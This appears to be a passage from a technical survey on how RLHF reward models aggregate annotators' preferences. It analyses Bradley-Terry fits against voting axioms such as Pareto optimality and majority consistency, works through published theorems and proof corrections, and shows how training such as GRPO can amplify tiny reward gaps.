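In both columns, a wins 1.2 contests on average, b wins 1.4 and c wins 0.4. But no set of rewards can match all three pairwise shares, because b's unanimous win over c requires a very large gap between their rewards, while a's narrow wins require a reward only slightly above both. The fit predicts too many wins for a over c and too few for a over b, so it ranks b above a even though a narrowly beats b.

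A linear reward can give these three candidates any reward gaps, so the linear fit coincides with the unrestricted one and makes the same mistake. PMC can therefore fail even without the linear restriction. With equal comparison counts, PO can fail only under that restriction, because the unrestricted fit always respects unanimity.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues present the same profile as a vote on favourite colours. They find it counterintuitive that a model would favour red, the Borda winner, when three of the five people put blue first. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. The usual criticism is that the rule rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some annotators love and others dislike.

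With three candidates, a simple inequality shows when the fit overrides the majority. Let u, v and w be the margins by which a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, where a margin is the share in favour minus the share against. The majority ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c, but b overtakes a when

w > 2u + v,

and c overtakes b when u > v + 2w. In the five-voter profile, u = v = 0.2 and w = 1, so the first inequality holds easily.

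Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how often such failures occur by drawing the three majority shares uniformly between 50% and 100%. The Bradley-Terry fit violated PMC in 16.6% of the draws. The exact figure is 1/6, because each inequality holds for 1/12 of the possible margins and the two cannot hold together. Real annotators' margins have no reason to be uniform, so this figure does not predict how often the fit would fail on their data. Some of the draws also could not come from voters with consistent rankings. For example, if everyone prefers a to b and b to c, everyone must also prefer a to c.

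### What changes when comparison counts differ

Real datasets rarely have the same number of comparisons for every pair. Noothigattu and colleagues allow any counts, including zero, and cover a broad family of models in which a beats b with probability F(r(a) − r(b)). The model is Bradley-Terry when F is the logistic function, and the older Thurstone–Mosteller model when F is the cumulative normal distribution. As in the Bradley-Terry fit, they choose the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable.

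**Pareto optimality.** The paper first considers a natural version of the axiom for comparison data, which requires a to score at least as high as b if a sometimes beats b and never loses to it. It rejects this version because the requirement can be too strong. If a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once, all three rewards would have to be equal, even though the evidence for a over b is much stronger than the evidence for the other two comparisons.

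The replacement condition requires a to beat b more often than it loses to b, and to have more wins and fewer losses than b against every other candidate. Under this condition, the fit never scores a below b, for any strictly increasing F. If it did, swapping their rewards would make the data more probable, but the fit already chooses the rewards that make the data most probable.

These conditions concern the counts, and a unanimous preference among the voters does not guarantee them. Suppose three equally common groups of voters have the rankings

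- a ≻ b ≻ f ≻ c,
- c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ f,
- f ≻ c ≻ a ≻ b.

Uneven data can produce a PO failure even when any reward is allowed. In one example, everyone prefers a to b, and the developer collects 300 comparisons for each of the pairs a–c, c–f and f–b, but only ten for a–b and none for the other pairs. If the results match the population, c beats a, f beats c and b beats f, each by 200 to 100, and a wins all ten comparisons with b. The Bradley-Terry fit nevertheless puts b's reward about 1.7 above a's, because the 900 indirect comparisons outweigh the ten direct ones. With equal counts for all six pairs, a would finish above b.

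**Monotonicity.** Adding a comparison in which a beats b never lowers a's reward relative to any other candidate's, and never raises b's. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this for every F that is strictly increasing, differentiable and log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards), and they regard it as their main result. It is easy to show that a's reward rises relative to b's, but harder to show that it doesn't fall relative to a third candidate's.

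With three candidates and r(a) fixed at 0, let ψ(x) be the best-fitting value of r(c) when r(b) = x. ψ is nondecreasing because c's best-fitting reward rises with b's if the two have been compared. ψ also does not depend on the number of comparisons between a and b. An extra win for a over b lowers r(b), so r(c) = ψ(r(b)) falls or stays the same. a's reward therefore rises relative to b's and does not fall relative to c's.

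Winner monotonicity follows because a voter who moves the top candidate up only turns some of that candidate's losses into wins. The order of the candidates below it may still change.

**Pairwise majority consistency** fails for every model in the family whose F is strictly log-concave. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The Bradley-Terry rewards are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c, so b ranks first even though a beats it.

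The general proof starts with three alternatives, where *a* ties 5 to 5 with both *b* and *c*, and *b* beats *c* by 100 to 1. By symmetry, the fit places *a* exactly halfway between *b* and *c*. If *a* then gains a tiny advantage in both of its tied contests, the majority ranking becomes *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*. But the rewards change continuously with the data, so *b* still has the highest reward if the advantage is small enough.

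Ge and colleagues say that these results depend strongly on unequal comparison counts. The example has unequal counts, but b would still finish first without them. If each pair kept its winning share but all pairs had the same number of comparisons, a's Borda score per voter would be 1.2 and b's about 1.31.

**Separability.** The counts matter for this axiom. Noothigattu and colleagues use its pairwise form and merge two datasets. In both, a beats c by 6 to 4. In the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b also beats a by 100 to 1. Each dataset alone ranks a above c. In the merged data, the two lopsided results favour c ≻ b ≻ a and outweigh a's 12 to 8 lead over c, so c ranks above a. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this reversal perfectly sensible, though it violates the axiom.

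The reversal cannot happen with Bradley-Terry when all voters submit complete rankings. The optimum of the logistic loss depends on the data only through each candidate's total wins, which in this case are its Borda points. These points add when two groups merge, so a candidate that outscores another in both groups also does so in the merged group. The Thurstone–Mosteller model does not guarantee this. With equal counts and three candidates, it violated the axiom in about 1.5% of the pairs of datasets that Noothigattu and colleagues sampled.

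### One annotator for each comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if its reward models violate the majority axioms. They argue that the violations occur only when several annotators judge the same pair, and that developers usually pay for only one label per pair.

Xiao and colleagues formally assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. Every share p(a ≻ b) is then 0 or 1, so a candidate's Borda score is the number of opponents it beats, which is its Copeland score. They conclude that ordinary Bradley-Terry training with unrestricted rewards satisfies both PMC and Condorcet consistency.

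The proof sets the derivatives of the loss to zero, which requires a finite minimum. The loss has no such minimum in the cases the theorem covers, because a Condorcet winner wins all its comparisons and raising its reward always reduces the loss. The conclusion still holds if the rule returns the limiting ranking. For PMC, this can be shown directly. If the labels agree with one ranking, rewards in that order can bring the loss as close to zero as desired, while rewards that reverse or tie any pair give a loss of at least ln 2 on that pair.

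Xiao and colleagues also report that PO fails under their assumption. Their example is a cycle of three labels, a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, which gives all three responses equal rewards. But they define unanimity as agreement among all the available comparisons of a pair, so a pair with only one label counts as unanimous. Their axiom therefore requires the reward to respect all three labels, which is impossible in a cycle. This failure is little evidence about whether a reward model respects real agreement among people.

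### Majority labels turn the fit into Copeland

When several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their votes with a single majority label before fitting the reward. The loss then has one term for each pair, whatever the size of the majority. The Borda proof still works with the vote shares rounded to 0 or 1, so the fitted reward now gives the Copeland ranking. On the five-voter profile, this is the majority ranking.

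With complete rankings and no tied contests, this method satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. PO holds because if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every opponent that b beats. These guarantees apply to unrestricted rewards. Ge and colleagues show that minimizing the same loss can violate PO when rewards must be linear.

Xiao and colleagues allow a developer to break ties arbitrarily, but this can violate PO. Suppose one voter ranks a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ f and another ranks c ≻ f ≻ a ≻ b. Both voters prefer a to b, and a and b each tie with both c and f. If the developer awards b both of its ties and a neither, b has two wins and a has one, so b ranks above a. Splitting each tie into two half-weight labels, one in each direction, removes the problem.

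Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent alignment systems reduce annotators' votes to a majority label and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. A developer who does this has switched from Borda to Copeland, perhaps without meaning to choose a voting rule.

Switching to majority labels discards the size of the majority, since a 3 to 2 vote and a 5 to 0 vote produce the same label. This conflicts with preference matching, another axiom that Xiao and colleagues propose. If there are only two responses, y and y′, and three of five people prefer y, the axiom requires output probabilities of 60% and 40%. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives exactly those probabilities. With majority labels, the reward gap grows without limit, and the probability of y approaches 100%. A developer therefore has to decide whether the reward should reflect how divided people are or only which side is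 larger.

### How far one label per comparison carries

The guarantee for single labels concerns a majority of one. It says that the reward follows the labels in the dataset, which may differ from what most people prefer. Suppose the developer draws one of the five voters at random for each of the three pairs. The label for b–c is always b ≻ c, while the labels for a–b and a–c each favour a with probability 0.6. The possible results are:

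| Labels for a–b and a–c | Probability | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a wins both | 36% | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| a beats b, c beats a | 24% | all equal |
| b beats a, a beats c | 24% | b ≻ a ≻ c |
| a loses both | 16% | b ≻ c ≻ a |

The fit always satisfies PMC with respect to its labels, but it recovers the population's majority ranking only 36% of the time. If one randomly chosen voter labels all three pairs, the figure rises to 60%, and the fit reproduces that voter's ranking. This labelling method is closer to the procedure that Xiao and colleagues quote from OpenAI's InstructGPT work, in which a labeller ranks four to nine responses to a prompt.

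Single labels estimate the Borda score rather than the Copeland score. A random annotator picks a over b with probability p(a ≻ b), so with one label per pair, a's expected number of wins is its Borda score divided by the number of voters. Collecting more single labels on similar material recovers the Borda ranking.

Reward models pool labels in this way because they share parameters across prompts and responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses the effect. If an embedding gives two responses the same vector, the reward model must give them the same score, and training fits the average of their comparisons. A richer embedding can separate the responses, but it can also expose cycles that no reward can fit. In experiments on three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues found that the loss beyond the unavoidable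 minimum was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size.

Suppose five prompts are so similar that their responses a, b and c have the same three vectors for every prompt, and each of the five voters labels a different prompt. Every pair of responses to a prompt then has exactly one annotator, as Xiao and colleagues assume. But the reward model has only three distinct rewards to fit to all 15 labels, which together make up the five-voter profile, so the fit again puts b first.

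Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement with majority rule is "largely incidental" and results from limited annotation budgets. Their theorem applies when each response's reward can be set independently, so it does not cover generalisation from one response to another, which is what developers train reward models to do.

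## Why a linear fit can reverse a unanimous preference

When every candidate can have its own reward and every pair is compared the same number of times, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks candidates by Borda score and therefore respects every unanimous preference. This guarantee is lost when rewards must be linear, and Ge and colleagues proved that linear rewards also break it under nearly every other convex loss a developer might use.

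### Which losses the theorem covers

Their Theorem 3.1 concerns loss-based rules whose loss function ℓ is never negative. Such a rule fails both PO and PMC if ℓ meets two conditions:

- ℓ(x) is lower than ℓ(0) for some x.
- ℓ is either nondecreasing and convex, or strictly convex.

Here x is the rejected candidate's reward minus the chosen candidate's, so a negative x means that the reward agrees with the voter.

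| Loss | ℓ(x) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | ln(1 + e^x) | Yes, increasing and convex |
| Exponential | e^x | Yes, increasing and convex |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + x) | Yes, nondecreasing and convex |
| Squared | (1 + x)² | Yes, strictly convex, though not monotone |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | No, ℓ(0) is already the minimum |
| Error count | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | No, not convex |

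The ReLU loss is degenerate because setting θ = 0 gives every candidate the same reward and makes the total loss zero. Every ranking then counts as optimal, so the rule doesn't favour any of them. Ge and colleagues leave out nonconvex losses because they are hard to optimise.

The theorem guarantees that each covered loss fails for some candidates and some profile, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The PMC half is less surprising than the PO half, since the Bradley-Terry fit can fail PMC even with unrestricted rewards.

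An unusual loss ℓ can fall below ℓ(0) when the rejected candidate is ahead, as ℓ(x) = (x − 1)² does at x = 1. One voter and two candidates are then enough for a reversal, because the rule lowers its loss by giving the rejected candidate the higher reward. The rest of the proof deals with losses that fall below ℓ(0) when the chosen candidate is ahead.

### Three candidates set the direction

The construction starts with a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A share p of the voters, more than half, rank a ≻ b ≻ c, and the others rank c ≻ b ≻ a, so the voters dispute every pair. Define

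g(x) = p · ℓ(−x) + (1 − p) · ℓ(x),

which is the average penalty per voter on a disputed pair when the majority's choice leads by x. Since c always has reward zero, the loss per voter is

g(r(a) − r(b)) + g(r(b)) + g(r(a)).

A linear reward can give these three candidates any gaps, so it is enough to find the best values of r(a) and r(b). For a fixed r(a), the first two gaps add up to r(a). Because g is convex, splitting that total equally is at least as good as any other split:

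g(r(a) − r(b)) + g(r(b)) ≥ 2g(r(a)/2).

There is therefore an optimum with r(b) halfway between r(a) and r(c). In terms of the parameters, θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a), so at this optimum θ₂ = 0 and the second feature has no weight. If ℓ is strictly convex, every optimum has this form.

With the logistic loss and p = 2/3, the optimum is about θ = (0.468, 0), which gives rewards of 0.936, 0.468 and 0.

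Ge and colleagues also have to prove that θ₁ is strictly positive, including for losses such as the hinge that are not strictly convex. Let h(r) = 2g(r/2) + g(r) be the loss when r(a) = r and b is halfway. They show that for some p there is a number w > 0 at which h is decreasing and g is increasing.

- Because h is still falling at w, the best r(a) is larger than w.
- Because g rises beyond w, the best r(b) is at most w. If both rewards were above w, subtracting the same amount from each would leave the gap between a and b unchanged and reduce the other two terms.

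Therefore r(a) > r(b), so θ₁ > 0. For the logistic loss with p = 2/3, g starts to rise at ln 2, about 0.693, and h keeps falling until 0.936, so any w between these two values works.

The argument requires a share p that suits the loss. With the hinge loss, the optimum is θ = (1, 0) when p = 3/4. When p = 3/5, θ = (0, 1) is one of several optima, so θ₁ can be zero and the argument fails.

### Adding near-copies

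The next step places a near-copy beside each candidate:

- a′ = a + (−ε, 0)
- b′ = b + (−ε, 0)
- c′ = c + (−ε, δε)

Here ε is a small positive number and δ lies between 0 and 1. The majority rank a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the minority rank c′ ≻ c ≻ b′ ≻ b ≻ a′ ≻ a. The two groups agree on only one of the fifteen pairs, both ranking c′ above c.

A linear reward gives c′ the score

r(c′) = ε(−θ₁ + δθ₂),

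while c still scores zero. The size of ε affects how far apart the two rewards are, but not which is higher. The fit ranks c above c′ whenever θ₁ > δθ₂.

When ε = 0, each copy coincides with its original, so each of the three original comparisons appears four times, once for every combination of original and copy. The three comparisons between a candidate and its own copy each contribute ℓ(0), whatever θ is. The loss is therefore four times the three-candidate loss plus a constant, so the best θ is unchanged. With the logistic loss and p = 2/3, this θ is (0.468, 0), which satisfies θ₁ > δθ₂ for every δ. For losses that might give the second feature some positive weight, Ge and colleagues make δ small enough that the inequality still holds.

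It remains to rule out a sudden jump in the optimum when ε becomes slightly positive. Disputed pairs prevent θ from becoming very large, because on such a pair any large gap heavily penalises one group or the other. The loss per voter is at least

(1 − p) · [ℓ(|θ₁|) + ℓ(|θ₁ + θ₂|)],

and ℓ grows without limit, so only a bounded region of θ is worth considering. The loss also changes continuously with θ and ε. Under these conditions Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result on how optima depend on a parameter, ensures that every optimum for a small enough ε lies close to an optimum for ε = 0. The strict inequality θ₁ > δθ₂ therefore survives, and the fit puts c above c′ against the wishes of every voter. This violates PO. It also violates PMC, because the majority's own ranking is feasible and the fit returns a different one.

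### An error in the published proof

The theorem assumes that every voter's ranking is feasible, so the proof must supply a parameter vector for each group. The vector θ = (−1, 0) works for the minority, but the one Ge and colleagues give for the majority, θ = (1, 1), is wrong. It gives c′ a reward of (δ − 1)ε, which is negative when δ is below 1, so these voters would rank c above c′ and there would be no unanimous preference to violate. A footnote in the paper lists the reward with the sign reversed, as (1 − δ)ε.

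Nasipuri and colleagues report that the proof contains an incorrect θ and has a correction, which they do not give. Hollender and Kraiczy repeat the vector (1, 1) in their summary of the example, but their own theorems use different constructions and do not depend on it.

A vector that works is θ = (δ, 2). It gives these rewards:

| Candidate | Reward |
|---|---|
| a | 2δ + 2 |
| a′ | 2δ + 2 − δε |
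| b | δ + 2 |
| b′ | δ + 2 − δε |
| c′ | δε |
| c | 0 |

These are in the majority's order for every ε below 1. The loss depends on the voters' rankings, not their vectors, so the rest of the proof stays the same.

Another fix is to keep (1, 1) and choose δ above 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does with δ = 2 in a simulation of the example. This works for the logistic loss, whose three-candidate optimum has θ₂ = 0, but the general proof must allow δ to be small.

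### A failure with four candidates

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that copying a single candidate is enough. We keep a, b and c, add c′ = (−ε, ε/2), and take three voters, two with θ = (1, 4) and one with θ = (−1, 0). (The vector (1, 4) is twice the repaired vector (δ, 2) with δ = 1/2.) For ε = 0.01, the rewards are as follows.

| Candidate | Features | Two voters at (1, 4) | One voter at (−1, 0) | Logistic fit |
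|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.868 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.531 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0024 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted vector is about θ = (0.337, 0.195). It ranks c above c′, even though all three voters rank c′ above c. The majority ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c, which two of the voters submitted, so the fit also fails pairwise majority consistency (PMC).

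The failure disappears if c′ moves further from c. With ε = 0.1, the voters submit the same rankings, but the fitted vector is about (0.165, 0.479), c′ scores 0.0074, and the model ranks the pair correctly. The order switches at an ε of about 0.08. The same three rankings of four candidates therefore lead to different results depending only on the distance between two of the feature vectors. Classical voting rules ignore this distance, but a loss-based rule with linear rewards uses it whether or not the developer intends it to.

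With the logistic loss, a linear fit can reverse a unanimous preference only if there are at least four candidates. If three candidates do not lie on a line, the linear fit coincides with the unrestricted one, which satisfies PO. If they do lie on a line, only two rankings are feasible, and each is the reverse of the other. Either all voters submit the same ranking, which the fit reproduces, or they are not unanimous on any pair.

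### How disagreement limits the size of θ

Without the linear restriction, the fit would put c′ level with b and about 1.14 above c, because c′ has 5 Borda points and c has 2. The features of c′ and c differ by only (−0.01, 0.005), so a linear reward needs a θ of length 100 or more to produce that gap. Such a reward would also put a gap of more than 40 between a and b or between b and c, and the voters disagree on both pairs.

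Gaps of that size greatly increase the loss on a disputed pair. When two of three voters prefer one candidate, and x is that candidate's lead, the loss includes a ln(1 + e^(−x)) term for each of the two and a ln(1 + e^x) term for the third. Their sum is smallest at x = ln 2, about 0.69. Beyond that, a larger lead increases the third voter's term by more than it reduces the other two. On a unanimous pair, every term is ln(1 + e^(−x)), so a larger lead always reduces the loss. In the four-candidate example, the voters dispute five pairs and agree on one. The five disputed pairs almost completely determine both components of θ, which in turn determine the order of c and c′.

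Hollender and Kraiczy isolate this effect in an example with only one voter. The voter has, for example, θ = (0.5, 1), and the candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter's rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the ranking is a ≻ c ≻ b. With no limit on the size of θ, the fit reproduces this ranking.

Now we require θ to have length 1. The comparisons of a with b and of a with c both have differences close to (1, 0), so together they add about 2 ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)) to the loss. The comparison of c with b adds about ln 2 whatever θ is, because the two candidates are so close that no θ of length 1 can separate their scores by more than 0.015. The best θ is therefore almost exactly (1, 0), and it ranks b above c even though the only voter prefers c to b.

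The reversal disappears if the limit on the length of θ is large enough. Once the lead of a is large, increasing it further barely reduces the loss, so the short comparison begins to affect the fit. With these numbers, the fit ranks c above b only once the limit reaches about 7.5.

Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a finite "budget". The one-voter example imposes this limit explicitly. With several voters, disagreement has a similar effect if the disputed differences span the feature space, because growing θ in any direction then makes some disputed gap too large. The proof of the theorem uses the same argument to keep θ in a bounded region.

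Two things decide how much influence a comparison has on θ: the length of its difference vector and how often it occurs. The gradient of the logistic loss makes this precise. One voter's choice of a over b contributes a vector pointing along x_a − x_b, with length

(1 − predicted probability of the choice) · |x_a − x_b|.

When ε = 0.01, the predicted probability for c′ and c is about a half and the distance between them is 0.011, so each voter contributes about 0.006. The distance between b and c is 1.41, more than a hundred times as large.

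The fitted θ has a loss of 3.904 per voter, while the best θ that does not put c above c′ has a loss of 3.908. Switching to the second θ would lower the loss on the unanimous pair by 0.001 but raise it on the disputed pairs by 0.005. If the unanimous comparison were counted a little more than eight times, the fitted θ would no longer put c above c′.

Halpern and colleagues give a similar account. The fit improves when a pair is ranked in the right order and also when the margin is wide. An unrestricted reward can adjust each margin separately, but a linear model sets them all with the same few parameters. It can therefore reverse a unanimous comparison that lies along a direction with little effect on the overall fit.

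### The objection that the reversed responses are nearly identical

A sceptic can reply that this reversal doesn't matter, because c and c′ have almost the same features. The fit separates them by only 0.0024, which predicts a 49.9% to 50.1% split in choices. If the voters' vectors measure how strongly they feel, the voters hardly care either, since the gap between c′ and c is 0.01 for each of them, compared with 1 between a and b. Halpern and colleagues observe that comparisons among near-duplicate responses carry little new information and may reflect idiosyncratic tastes.

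This is correct for that one pair, but a linear reward that reverses a small difference also reverses every larger difference in the same direction. For example, a new response d′ might have the features of another response, d, plus (−2, 1), which is 200 times the difference between c′ and c. Each of the three voters prefers d′ to d by 2, twice the gap between a and b. The fitted reward puts d′ 0.48 below d and predicts that only 38% of choices would favour d′.

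Hollender and Kraiczy argue that PO should cover such unseen comparisons, because developers use reward models on responses that nobody has judged. They restate the axiom to require that the reward increase in every direction of feature space that all voters prefer. In the four-candidate example, the three voters agree on a 76-degree range of directions, but the fitted reward decreases across 46 degrees of it, or 60%. In the original six-candidate construction, as ε goes to zero, the fitted θ points exactly opposite to the minority's vector (−1, 0), so it reverses everything the minority prefers, including everything on which the voters agree.

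The reversed pair in the data need not be nearly identical either. The theorem lets ε shrink so that the proof works for every loss, but a reversal can also happen at a larger distance if disputed comparisons are frequent enough. Suppose annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Ten prompts each have three responses whose features differ in the same way as those of a, b and c, and two of the three voters rank them a ≻ b ≻ c while the third reverses the order. An eleventh prompt has two responses, and the features of the better one equal those of the worse one plus (−0.5, 0.25). All three voters prefer the better response, by half as much as the gap between a and b. The logistic fit is then about θ = (0.337, 0.222), which scores the better response 0.11 below the worse one, compared with a gap of 0.34 between a and b.

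Such an example depends on an imbalance in the data. Annotators often disagreed about some differences, but made only one comparison between responses that differ in the direction they agreed on. If that direction were as well represented as the others, the fit would probably match the unanimous preference. The theorem alone does not show that real data have this imbalance.

### What strong optimisation does to a small gap

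A small reward gap can still have a large effect when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak (a large β). Exact training multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, so a gap of 0.0024 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of e^(0.0024β). This factor is about 1.002 when β is 1 and about 11 when β is 1,000.

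In the four-candidate example, this hardly matters if all four candidates are responses to one prompt, because c and c′ both score far below a and strong training makes both extremely rare. Amplification is a problem only when the reversed pair scores at or near the top for its prompt.

That can happen with only two prompts. Let the first have the responses a, b and c, with the same two-to-one split among the voters. Let the second have two responses with features that differ by (−0.01, 0.005), and let all three voters prefer the same one. The logistic fit is about θ = (0.443, 0.042), and the response that everybody prefers scores 0.0042 lower. If the starting model writes each of the two half the time, the trained model writes the worse one with these probabilities:

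| β | Probability of the worse response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Some training algorithms can enlarge small gaps even without a large β. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In its original form, it also divides each response's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a paper on when reinforcement learning teaches a language model to bluff, points out that if a group contains only two reward values, the size of the gap between them cancels, and the result depends only on how many responses receive each value. If GRPO draws eight responses to the second prompt, four of each kind, it gives the worse ones +1 and the better ones −1, just as it would if the gap were 4 instead of 0.004.

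*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the same problem with two groups of rewards, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both groups produce the same updates, although the differences in the first are ten times as large. In the paper's diagnostic run, a version that subtracts the average but skips the division improved faster as training went on and reached a higher peak. This single run used a different kind of reward, so it is modest evidence about GRPO in general, but the arithmetic holds for any reward.

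Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when a group also contains much better or much worse responses, because these increase the standard deviation and the tiny gap stays tiny. The danger is greatest when every sampled response is a variant of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues expect such variants to be common, since language models tend to concentrate on a few ways of answering a prompt and produce many paraphrases of each. Which variant the model writes makes no difference if they are equivalent, but it matters if they differ in one respect that barely changes the embedding and that every annotator would notice, such as a wrong digit in a dosage.

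## Whether polynomial and neural reward models avoid the failure

A linear fit can reverse a unanimous preference because the same few weights have to account for every comparison. A more flexible reward might get the unanimous pair right without fitting the other comparisons worse. Hollender and Kraiczy test this by keeping the voters linear and letting the reward be a polynomial in the features or a small neural network. For any polynomial degree or network width fixed in advance, they construct data on which the best-fitting reward still reverses a unanimous preference.

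### Polynomial rewards

With two features x and y, a reward of degree 2 is a weighted sum of x, y, x², xy and y², plus a constant. Higher degrees add higher powers and products. The theorem covers any loss ℓ that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with ℓ′(0) > 0. The last condition means that if two candidates are tied, giving the rejected one a small lead raises the loss. The logistic, exponential and squared losses qualify. The hinge loss does not, because it is piecewise linear and therefore not strictly convex, but Ge and colleagues' theorem for linear rewards does cover it.

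For every such loss and every degree d, the rule that fits a polynomial of degree at most d fails both PO and PMC. Two features and three voters are enough to show this. Two voters have θ = (1, 0) and care only about x, while the third has θ = (0, 1) and cares only about y. If the voters are principles, x could be helpfulness, with a weight of 2, and y could be honesty, with a weight of 1.

All the candidates except one lie along a trade-off, each with more x and less y than the one before, so the voters disagree about every pair. The remaining candidate is a near-copy of the first, slightly better on both features, and all three voters prefer it to the original. The other positions are chosen so that the best polynomial is −x − y before the copy is moved away from the original.

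This reward fits the trade-off well, though it seems absurd that it falls whenever a response becomes more helpful or more honest. Along the lines that hold the candidates, y falls twice as fast as x rises, so −x − y increases in the direction the majority prefers. Apart from the near-copy, the data contain no pair in which one response is better on both features, so the loss barely penalizes such a reward.

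### The construction with numbers

The construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 candidates, which is four for a linear reward. The squared loss ℓ(x) = (1 + x)² makes this case solvable by hand. If the majority's choice leads by t on a disputed pair, the average penalty per voter is

(2/3)(1 − t)² + (1/3)(1 + t)² = (t − 1/3)² + 8/9,

so each disputed pair pulls the lead towards 1/3.

Call the candidates c₁, c₂ and c₃, and let c₁′ be the near-copy of c₁. Suppose at first that c₁′ coincides with c₁ and that both have reward zero. Every comparison with c₁ then appears twice, and the loss is a constant plus

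2(r₂ − 1/3)² + 2(r₃ − 1/3)² + (r₃ − r₂ − 1/3)².

The minimum is at r₂ = 1/4 and r₃ = 5/12. If c₁ is at the origin, and c₂ and c₃ are the points on the line 2x + y = 1 where −x − y equals 1/4 and 5/12, respectively, then the reward −x − y gives every candidate its ideal score. No other linear reward does, because the values at two linearly independent feature vectors determine both weights.

The last step is to move c₁′ to (ε, ε). With ε = 0.001, the best linear reward has θ of about (−0.91, −0.93).

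| Candidate | Features | Two voters at (1, 0) | One voter at (0, 1) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₃ | (1.417, −1.833) | 1.417 | −1.833 | 0.412 |
| c₂ | (1.25, −1.5) | 1.25 | −1.5 | 0.254 |
| c₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₁′ | (0.001, 0.001) | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0018 |

Every voter prefers c₁′ to c₁, and the fit ranks them the other way round. The reversal lasts until ε reaches about 0.012.

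A quadratic reward has five weights that affect the ranking, so more candidates are needed to constrain them. The construction has eight: c₁ at the origin, its near-copy, three candidates on the line 2x + y = 1 and three on the line 2x + y = 2. With the squared loss, the ideal rewards of the last six are 3/24, 5/24, 7/24, 9/24, 11/24 and 13/24, and each candidate again lies where −x − y equals its ideal reward.

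To see that no other quadratic achieves these scores, suppose that one did, and subtract −x − y from it. The difference is zero at three points on each line. Along a line, a quadratic is an ordinary quadratic in one variable, which cannot have three zeros unless it is zero everywhere. The difference must therefore vanish on both lines, which forces it to have the form

C(2x + y − 1)(2x + y − 2).

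At the origin this equals 2C. It must also be zero there, because c₁ has reward zero under both polynomials. So C = 0 and the two polynomials are the same.

The reversal still occurs here despite the extra freedom of a quadratic, but the near-copy must now be closer, within about ε = 0.005.

For a general degree d, the same argument uses d parallel lines with d + 1 candidates on each. At degree 10, there are 112 candidates and the polynomial has 66 coefficients. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove the steps that are easy for the squared loss. Strict convexity makes the ideal rewards unique, and the condition ℓ′(0) > 0 and the majority's larger weight together ensure that these rewards follow the majority's order.

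As in the linear proof, Berge's maximum theorem implies that the best polynomial stays close to −x − y when the near-copy moves a little. If the coefficients of x and y both stay within 1/2 of −1, the near-copy's score is at most −ε plus a term of order ε², so it is negative for small ε. PMC fails in the same example. Two of the three voters submit the majority ranking, and the reward x produces it, but the fit returns a different ranking.

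### Networks with one hidden layer

Polynomials are rarely used as reward models, so a result about neural networks is more relevant. Hollender and Kraiczy mention only polynomials in the abstract of their ICLR 2026 conference version, but the revised paper adds a theorem on networks of the form

f(x, y) = β + Σ αᵢ · max(0, aᵢx + bᵢy + ηᵢ),

with d terms in the sum. Each term is a hidden unit with the ReLU activation, which is zero on one side of a line and rises steadily on the other. The line is called the unit's hinge. Between the hinges the network is linear, so its graph is a surface made of flat pieces.

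The theorem makes the same assumptions about the loss. For every d of at least 2, there is a finite bound W such that the rule fails PO when the network has d hidden units and all its parameters lie between −W and W. Two features and three voters are again enough to produce the failure.

The theorem covers only the PO failure, but its example also violates PMC. The majority's ranking follows the order of x. Two hidden units can reproduce this ranking as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), but the fitted network reverses one pair in it.

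In the construction, the other candidates require all of the network's hinges. Otherwise, the network could do what a polynomial cannot, which is to place a hinge close to the unanimous pair and bend the surface just enough to order that pair correctly.

With two hidden units, the construction has 27 candidates and the network has nine parameters. The target reward depends only on x + y, rising with slope 1 as x + y falls below zero and with a steeper slope M after a second hinge. Twelve candidates lie in the strip where the slope is 1 and twelve in the strip where it is M, with no three on a line. They are placed so that the target reward gives every candidate its ideal score when the near-copy coincides with its original. Any other optimal network must then match those scores up to a constant. The rest of the argument shows that it must also have the same shape as the target reward near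 the original and its near-copy.

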